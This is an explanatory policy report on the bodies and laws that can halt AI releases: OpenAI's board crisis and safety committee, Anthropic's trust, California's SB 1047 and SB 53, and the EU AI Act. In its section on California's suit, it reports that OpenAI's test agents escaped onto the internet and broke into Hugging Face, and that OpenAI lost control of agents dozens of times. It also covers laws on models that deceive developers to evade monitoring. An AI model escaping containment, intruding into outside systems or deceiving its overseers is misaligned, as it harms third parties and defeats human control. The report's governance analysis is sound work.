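GM did not mention the suspension in its announcement. It blamed the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told investors that the company wanted to concentrate on driver assistance, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development*. GM had little reason to remind investors of a safety scandal, so the omission does not show whether the suspension influenced its decision. The law firm's investigation does not settle the question either, since Smith found that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

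Cost was certainly a large part of Cruise's problems. The company lost nearly $2 billion in 2022, before the collision. In July 2024 GM shelved the Origin, a shuttle without a steering wheel that Cruise had planned to use, partly because of uncertainty over federal rules on its unusual design, which would have existed even without California's suspension.

Silicon UK attributes Cruise's slow progress to "regulatory red tape" as well as the 2023 accident. The permits alone are a poor explanation, because Waymo needed them too. Waymo was ahead partly because its owner, Alphabet, was willing to keep funding it. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported an operating loss of $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million for the division that includes Waymo. The division contains other businesses, so not all of that loss is Waymo's. Alphabet could afford the loss because it made an overall operating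 profit of $40.6 billion that quarter.

Still, the suspension worsened both of the problems GM cited. Cruise had no driverless service in its home city for more than thirteen months, while it kept spending money and Waymo gained customers. The market was more competitive in December 2024 partly because Cruise had been out of it.

Lost trust probably kept Cruise's driverless taxis off California's roads for longer. Cruise recalled its cars for a software change about two weeks after the suspension order, but it never got its driverless permits back in the state. A software change could address the faulty maneuver, but the DMV had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, and a regulator that doubts a company's account of a crash has reason to doubt its account of the repair. If Cruise had described the dragging plainly on October 3, the DMV might still have suspended the permits,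 but it would have had fewer grounds, and Cruise would have had an easier time regaining them.

The DMV's order alone took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads in October 2023, but it was only part of the reason they never returned. The department had told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement. GM decided that getting reinstated and then catching up with Waymo was not worth spending another billion dollars a year.

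## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman

GM could close Cruise because it owned about 90% of the company and paid its bills. OpenAI's board had just as much legal authority over its company in November 2023, but others supplied the money and computing power. On November 17 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

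The directors did not order OpenAI to stop or delay any product, and ChatGPT stayed available throughout, so the restraint lasted zero days by the measure used for the other cases. The episode is included because the same directors could lawfully have blocked a release, and their defeat suggests that such an order might have been hard to sustain.

### Who controlled OpenAI in 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money. Investors could earn profits up to a cap, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Microsoft invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2024), much of it as computing power in its own data centers,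 but it had no seat on the board.

The nonprofit's directors controlled the company and owed their duty to the mission. They could dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model even if investors lost everything, and OpenAI had warned investors of this in writing. In November 2023 the board had six directors. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at CSET; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

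Employees also had a financial interest in growth, because their pay included a share of the company's future profits. That November, investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy some of those shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early in the year. A crisis could therefore cost an ordinary engineer a lot of money.

### Five days in November

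On Friday, November 17, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley dismissed Altman over a video call. They announced, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this hindered its ability to do its job. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned within hours. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

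On Saturday investors pressed the board to take Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman over malfeasance or the company's financial, safety or security practices. This left employees with no reason for the dismissal that they could weigh against losing him.

Altman returned to the office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive, moved to rehire him, according to Fortune (2023). The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research group.

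On Monday employees published a letter saying they might resign and follow Altman unless the directors reinstated him and then resigned themselves. They said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for all employees. By the evening 738 of about 770 had signed. One of them was Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer confirmed that it would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined. The same day, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's voice feature to free users. Late that night Pacific time, early on Wednesday, November 22, on the East Coast, OpenAI announced a deal to bring Altman back.

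The deal gave OpenAI a new board of three. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. D'Angelo was the only previous director to stay. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation, so the previous directors got some of what they wanted. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board, and the share sale went through early the next year.

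### What the directors objected to

OpenAI (2023) announced that Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale for the investigation. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024), it found that the dismissal was a "consequence of a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust", and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* reported that the firm also found the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

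OpenAI published only a summary of the findings. Taylor and Summers owed their seats to the deal that reinstated Altman, and a finding that he deserved dismissal would have reopened the crisis they had been appointed to end. But Taylor acknowledged that the old directors had acted in good faith and "did not anticipate some of the instability" that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024).

More evidence came out under oath in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the company to trial, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Toner testified that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, and that their discussions began when Sutskever confided his concerns, Newsday reported. Sutskever said he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" for directors, according to RTÉ. Murati complained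 that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Sutskever and Murati have since founded labs that compete with OpenAI, so neither is a disinterested witness. That objection applies less to Toner and McCauley. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had on several occasions given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

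That account is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. The directors may have had no complaint about any particular product but concluded that they could not oversee safety if they could not believe what the chief executive told them. Reuters reported at the time that researchers had sent the board a letter warning of a dangerous breakthrough. The Verge's source denied that the board had received one, and the directors' later accounts of the dismissal do not depend on it.

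### Why legal control was not enough

The directors gave way because nearly all of OpenAI's employees were about to leave, which would have left the board with the company's name, some contracts and a few dozen people. No court had overruled the directors, and nobody else had the legal power to remove them. Employees were free to join a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Microsoft had the money to pay them, the computers they would need, and a license to use OpenAI's existing models.

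The board could have let OpenAI collapse. Toner reportedly told executives that the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a witness at the 2026 trial made a related argument. She accepted that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Yet a collapse would not have slowed AI by much, because the same people would have resumed the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss them. Microsoft's offer therefore removed the board's best reason for holding out as well as its ability to do so.

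It is uncertain how many employees would have left. One told Business Insider afterwards that nobody had wanted to go to Microsoft. Moving would have meant losing the share sale, which was worth more to many of them than a salary. But the directors had to judge the threat over a weekend, with the chief scientist and the interim chief executive they had appointed both siding against them.

A different order from a nonprofit board might not have failed in the same way. The directors removed a popular leader, gave staff a one-line reason, and had not prepared the investor on whom OpenAI depended. Holding back one model for a stated defect would affect staff far less, since they would keep their jobs, their leader and their shares. Few of them would resign over a few weeks' delay. A long halt, or one that threatened the company's value, would provoke a reaction closer to that of November 2023.

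### What the attorneys general required

The old structure lasted almost two more years. Within the first year, OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could object because both supervise charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

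Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. Under their pressure, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and OpenAI removed the cap on investors' profits. When the deal closed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%.

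The foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, and the two states made OpenAI promise to protect that control:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or of the company's mission.

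In this arrangement, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee is the body that could stop a model. In September 2024, before the restructuring, OpenAI gave the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The 2025 agreements confirmed that the committee's authority covers even releases that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. The California Attorney General also required a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can demand other safeguards during both development and deployment, but the only stoppage named in the agreement is halting a release.

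Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He may attend every meeting of the company's board, and the company must give him whatever its directors receive. The agreement ends only if both sides consent, and a court in San Francisco can settle disputes over it. The directors in 2023 had no outside authority of that kind supporting them.

The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI wanted to change its legal form and needed them not to object. They could not have demanded the same of a lab that had always been an ordinary company.

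### Whether the committee has stopped a release

There is no public evidence that the committee halted a release in 2026. OpenAI delayed its Astra model that summer and withheld a successor in September, but its account of the first delay, *Path to Astra* (2026), does not mention the committee. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the second delay to researchers' concerns. The committee may have pressed for either delay in private. According to Tech Now's *Who Is Zico Kolter*, Kolter has declined to say whether the committee has ever blocked a release, citing confidentiality.

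The committee can influence releases without rejecting any, because executives may hold back a model they expect it to reject. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening or the committee is approving everything. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory", citing a lack of evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit arguably tried to do so only once, when its board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

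The committee also depends on the company for most of what it knows. Under the 2024 arrangement, OpenAI's leadership briefs it on safety evaluations before major releases, but the board dismissed Altman in 2023 because the directors no longer trusted what he told them. Kolter's right to attend meetings helps, but a committee of part-time directors still needs staff inside the company who will find and report problems. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

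That fall OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press, said they had acted within the company's norms, and warned that their dismissal was making colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They ended the letter by recalling the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees had posted in November 2023 in support of Altman. Employees had power over the company then because almost all of them were threatening to leave at once, but three researchers do not have that power, even if they are right.

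Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the board they are supposed to supervise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreements, counts only two of eleven who do not. They are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback. Christiano joined the foundation's board and its safety committee in September 2026, about six weeks before California's deadline for a second director who was not on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* also says that D'Angelo, one of the committee's original members, held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

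Christiano is an uncomfortable choice for the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 15% over three years but stressed that the number was rough. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that a confidential committee cannot meet by itself.

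The committee faces far more commercial pressure than the 2023 board did. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The restructuring made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft, which gave up its exclusive right to supply cloud computing. But OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, Fortune (2025) reported, and it needs revenue from new models to pay for it. If the committee held up an important model for months, it would put those payments at risk.

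### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Christiano had earlier been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, another attempt to solve the same problem. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with ordinary investors and was never a nonprofit. It set up the trust to give people with no financial stake in the company a say over who runs it. The trust holds a special class of shares whose only important right is to elect directors. At first it could elect one of five, and Anthropic designed that number to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

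The trust's main power is slow and indirect. Trustees can put careful people on the board and replace them if they disappoint, and a board majority can dismiss a chief executive or refuse a release. The trustees cannot do either themselves, except that Anthropic's voluntary safety framework requires their approval when a model goes ahead partly because it adds little to existing risk.

| Body | Power over the chief executive | Power over a release | Who can take the power away |
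|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 | Could dismiss him | Could refuse it | Only the directors themselves |
| OpenAI's safety committee today | None of its own | Can halt it | The foundation's board, within the limits of its agreements with the states |
| Anthropic's trust | Only through the directors it elects | Must approve in one situation, under company policy | A large enough majority of shareholders |

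Anthropic included the shareholders' override as a safeguard in case the trust worked badly. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains seats. OpenAI's investors had no such right in 2023 and had to rely on the staff's threat to leave.

The trust has an advantage over OpenAI's old board because the directors it chooses sit alongside founders and investors' representatives and would have to argue with them before acting. That makes a surprise dismissal less likely and a decision to hold back more likely to last. But Anthropic's researchers are as free to resign as OpenAI's were, and Amazon and Google, which supply much of the company's computing power, also develop competing models and would have strong reasons to hire them.

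## California's vetoed AI safety bill and the state laws that followed

A board can hold back only its own company's models, and its staff can leave for a rival, whereas a statute binds rivals too. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made it illegal to release a frontier model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so it never delayed a release. California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models, but neither law includes the power to block a release.

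### What SB 1047 would have done

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered new models made by retraining a covered one, if the retraining was itself large and cost more than $10 million. The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harms, which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and equally serious crimes by a model acting with little human oversight.

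Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model from theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer would also have had to write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had followed the plan. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to be able to cut off a customer's training run.

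One sentence of SB 1047 would have barred a developer from making a model available to the public or to customers if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It would also have barred the developer from using such a model in-house for anything except training and evaluation. Outsiders now have little say over internal use.

Under the vetoed bill, developers would have made the first judgment about risk, without needing a license or advance approval from the state. If the attorney general disagreed, he could have sued for an injunction, damages or a fine. Only he could have enforced the main duties, though an employee punished for reporting a danger could also have gone to court. The attorney general's power would have been weaker than the one the Department of Motor Vehicles used against Cruise, which lost its permits before it could argue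 its case. An AI lab could have kept selling its model until a judge ordered it to stop.

### How the bill passed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. An early version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), would have set up a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. Legislators later gave that role to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. The board would have approved yearly updates to the computing thresholds, but it could not have voted on individual models.

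The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill. Wiener argued that governments had a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands". Much of Silicon Valley staunchly opposed the bill, including OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should take the lead on national security risks (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The California Chamber of Commerce feared for the state's economy, and said after the veto that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and put California's position as the industry's global hub at tremendous risk (CalChamber, 2024).

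The bill passed both houses by wide margins, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of the members of each house, which is 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate vote met that threshold, but the Assembly vote was six short.

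### Newsom's reasons

Newsom objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how models were used, applying strict standards to a large system's most basic functions whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought any such law should rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and that this bill did not.

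Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto "a setback for responsible AI development around the world" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Wiener called it a setback for everyone who believed in overseeing massive corporations. According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, he also objected that the governor's message criticized the bill from several directions, including for not going far enough.

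Newsom's complaint about size looks weaker because a year later he signed SB 53, a replacement law open to the same objections. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it is even less likely to reach a small developer with a dangerous specialized model. Like SB 1047, it does not separate risky uses from harmless ones. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year, but changing SB 53's threshold requires a new act of the legislature.

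A reasonable answer is that a crude threshold does little damage if a developer that crosses it has to publish a document, and much more if a judge may then keep the developer's product off the market. The rest of the case for the veto also concerns how the bar on release would have worked.

In 2024 there was no agreed test for whether a model posed an "unreasonable" risk of enabling, say, a biological attack. The bill listed factors a court could consider, such as the quality of a developer's safety plan and how it compared with those of similar companies, but made none of them conclusive. A developer would have had to guess, knowing that the attorney general might judge the guess after something had gone wrong. The prohibition also covered modified copies, including many that outsiders had retrained. A company that published its model's weights could have been held responsible for changes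 it could neither see nor undo, so its safest course would have been not to publish them.

The computing threshold has also become outdated because it did not count the computing power a model uses while it runs, which Bengio and colleagues identified as a growing source of progress.

These are good reasons to have written the bar more carefully, but weaker reasons to have none. A narrower version could have covered only models the developer itself hosts, or only a short list of dangerous abilities with agreed tests, but Newsom's message did not ask for one. His argument that evidence was lacking was also strongest in 2024, while the bill's fines would have applied only to violations from 2026 onward, when models were far more capable.

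### What the later laws require

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In a message quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), he said the law would establish state-level oversight of advanced AI. The table compares the main provisions of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) with those of the vetoed bill.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
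|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general bar |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal duty of reasonable care | The developer must publish a plan and follow it, but chooses the contents |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
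| Report on each new model | Statement of compliance to the attorney general within 30 days | Public report by the day of release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Most of SB 53 governs what developers disclose. A large developer must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarize its tests whenever it releases a model, and avoid materially false statements about either. These requirements delay a release by no more than the time it takes to write the report.

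SB 53 also requires a large developer to "comply with" its own published plan. If OpenAI released a model that its framework rates High without adequate safeguards, it would now break California law as well as company policy. The law thus gives legal force to any promise a lab has chosen to make about holding back a model. But the lab can withdraw that promise by changing its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require anyone to approve the justification.

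SB 53 also defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model that acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after somebody has been hurt or the damage is enormous. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior. A lab could therefore lose control of an AI agent repeatedly without having to tell California, as long as nobody was injured and the agent did not deceive the lab.

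After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that advises legislators, predicted that other states would copy the bill or do something similar, according to the Associated Press' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. New York came closest with the RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025. That version barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

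### What a fine costs a lab

Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or departing from its own plan, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue count as large developers, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. By comparison, OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft.

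SB 1047 tied its maximum fines to the cost of the computing used to train a model. For the cheapest model it covered, the limits would have been about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for another. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, they would have been $100 million and $300 million. The bill allowed these fines only where a violation had harmed people or property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a lab with a valuable model, an injunction to stop selling it would have mattered more than a fine, which the lab could treat as a business expense.

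### Why disclosure survived and blocking did not

The veto largely determined what the next bill could contain. Newsom convened a group of experts, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put their recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Two of the three groups that had sponsored SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, evidently preferring a weak law to a second veto.

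One explanation is that legislators wanted evidence before they gave anyone the power to stop a product. A state that does not know what its labs are building is badly placed to decide which models are too dangerous to sell. This explanation fits SB 53's opening section, which says that incident reports will let the government monitor and respond to risks, and that more legislation may later be needed for smaller developers.

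An earlier draft of SB 53 required outside audits from 2030, which would have produced the kind of evidence the state lacked. Legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, made summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models confidential, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. A committee analysis says that they narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns".

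Cost to the labs explains the pattern better. The major labs were already publishing safety frameworks by 2025, as SB 53 acknowledges, so a requirement to publish one added little to what they did. It even helped them slightly, since competitors would have to do the same. Anthropic supported the bill. Several business groups still opposed it or wanted changes, but the Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). By contrast, a bar on release could have cost a lab all the income from a model, and no one could predict when that would happen.

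New York's experience suggests that the outcome in California did not depend only on Newsom's preferences. New York's legislature passed a similar bar on releases, and Governor Hochul had it removed. Hochul also faced a federal push to override state AI laws and heavy election spending by AI companies, both of which began after Newsom's veto. In both states, a majority of legislators voted for the power to block a release, but the governor had to sign the bill.

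### California's suit against OpenAI

In September 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into OpenAI. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta served a subpoena on September 30 and was monitoring whether the wider industry was complying with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose safety committee can halt a release.

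The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that long predate frontier models. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state act against interference with rights a whole community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived people by promising strict controls on its experiments. He also alleges that it endangered anyone with a computer on the internet by testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape.

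The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the escape for weeks and learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

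Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices he calls unlawful and to remove the nuisance. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A judge could instead count each customer OpenAI misled as a violation, which would make the total far larger.

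The suit is unlikely to take ChatGPT away from anyone. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards into the models it releases but leaves them out while training and testing new ones. An order would therefore mainly affect work inside the lab. A judge might require isolated test environments or constant monitoring, and might forbid certain experiments until OpenAI had them in place. That could delay the next model, because a lab cannot easily finish a model without testing its hacking abilities. It would also be unusual for an outsider to restrict this stage of development, which most laws barely regulate.

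SB 1047 would have required a safety plan, a working shutdown and reasonable care before training started, so Bonta could have pointed to specific duties. Part of the case would still have been hard, because the bill's bar on use exempted "reasonable evaluation" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. Under the laws Bonta is using, he first has to persuade a judge that careless testing of AI is a public nuisance. OpenAI can continue in the meantime unless the judge grants an early order, and an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors.

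Four days earlier, four advocacy groups had asked for something much broader when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. They want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that none of the five has a realistic plan to prevent harm from systems it does not understand. The injunction would halt more commercial AI than any other measure in the country, and because it would cover all five, none would gain an advantage over the others by being left out.

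The groups face a harder task than Bonta. Unlike him, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law generally have to show that they lost money or property. The groups are also asking a trial judge to hold five of the world's richest companies to a stricter limit than the one Newsom vetoed.

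## The European Union's AI Act: duties postponed and a ban brought in

The EU's AI Act lets European officials act against an AI product because the product itself is too dangerous to sell, a power that California's governor refused to give his attorney general. The Act entered into force in August 2024 but takes effect in stages, and officials could use most of it only from August 2026. Days before that date, lawmakers amended the Act to postpone its most expensive duties by a year or more and to ban AI systems that undress people in pictures.

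### How the Act can take a product off the market

The Act regulates AI systems much as the EU regulates toys or lifts. A company that sells an AI system (a "provider") must meet requirements that depend on the system's risk. If it does not, market surveillance authorities can act.

The Act has banned eight practices outright since February 2025, including scoring citizens by their social behavior, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*. Breaking a ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

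The Act sets conditions for selling "high-risk" systems, but these conditions do not apply yet. High-risk systems are those used in fields such as hiring, education, credit and policing, or as safety parts of products such as medical devices. Once the conditions apply, a provider will have to control a system's risks, check its training data, make human oversight possible and show, in some cases to an outside assessor, that the system meets the Act's requirements. A system that fails could not lawfully go on sale.

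A national authority must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it tells the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company does not comply, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market (European Commission, *Article 79*). Other countries and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the Act's bans.

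The Commission's AI Office replaces national authorities as the regulator of many of the best-known products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, gives it sole authority over most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and over systems built into the largest online platforms, such as Grok on X. The office can inspect a company's offices, withdraw a system and charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it disobeys.

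The European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that ignores the request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 requires a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission can request measures to reduce a model's risks, but requires only that a recall be necessary and appropriate. A provider would surely challenge a recall that rested on less evidence than the Commission would need to request a new safeguard.

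| Power | Who uses it | In force in December 2026? | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on particular practices | National authorities and the AI Office | Yes, the newest since December 2 | No product withdrawn |
| Conditions for selling high-risk systems | Providers must meet them before sale | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 | None possible yet |
| Withdrawal or recall of an AI system | National authorities and the AI Office | Yes, since August 2 | None |
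| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | The Commission | Yes, since August 2 | None, only requests for information |

The power to withdraw systems is weaker for now than the table suggests. An authority must first find that a system breaks a requirement, and lawmakers have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, an authority can act against banned practices and some failures to label AI content, but it has few rules to enforce against a dangerous hiring tool. Some countries were also late in setting up an authority.

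### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that were not already talking to the office informally. Some questions were about security and others about copyright.

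The Commission first spoke of recalls in public on September 11, after a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents got into outside systems. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing the frontier models Mythos 5, from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI.

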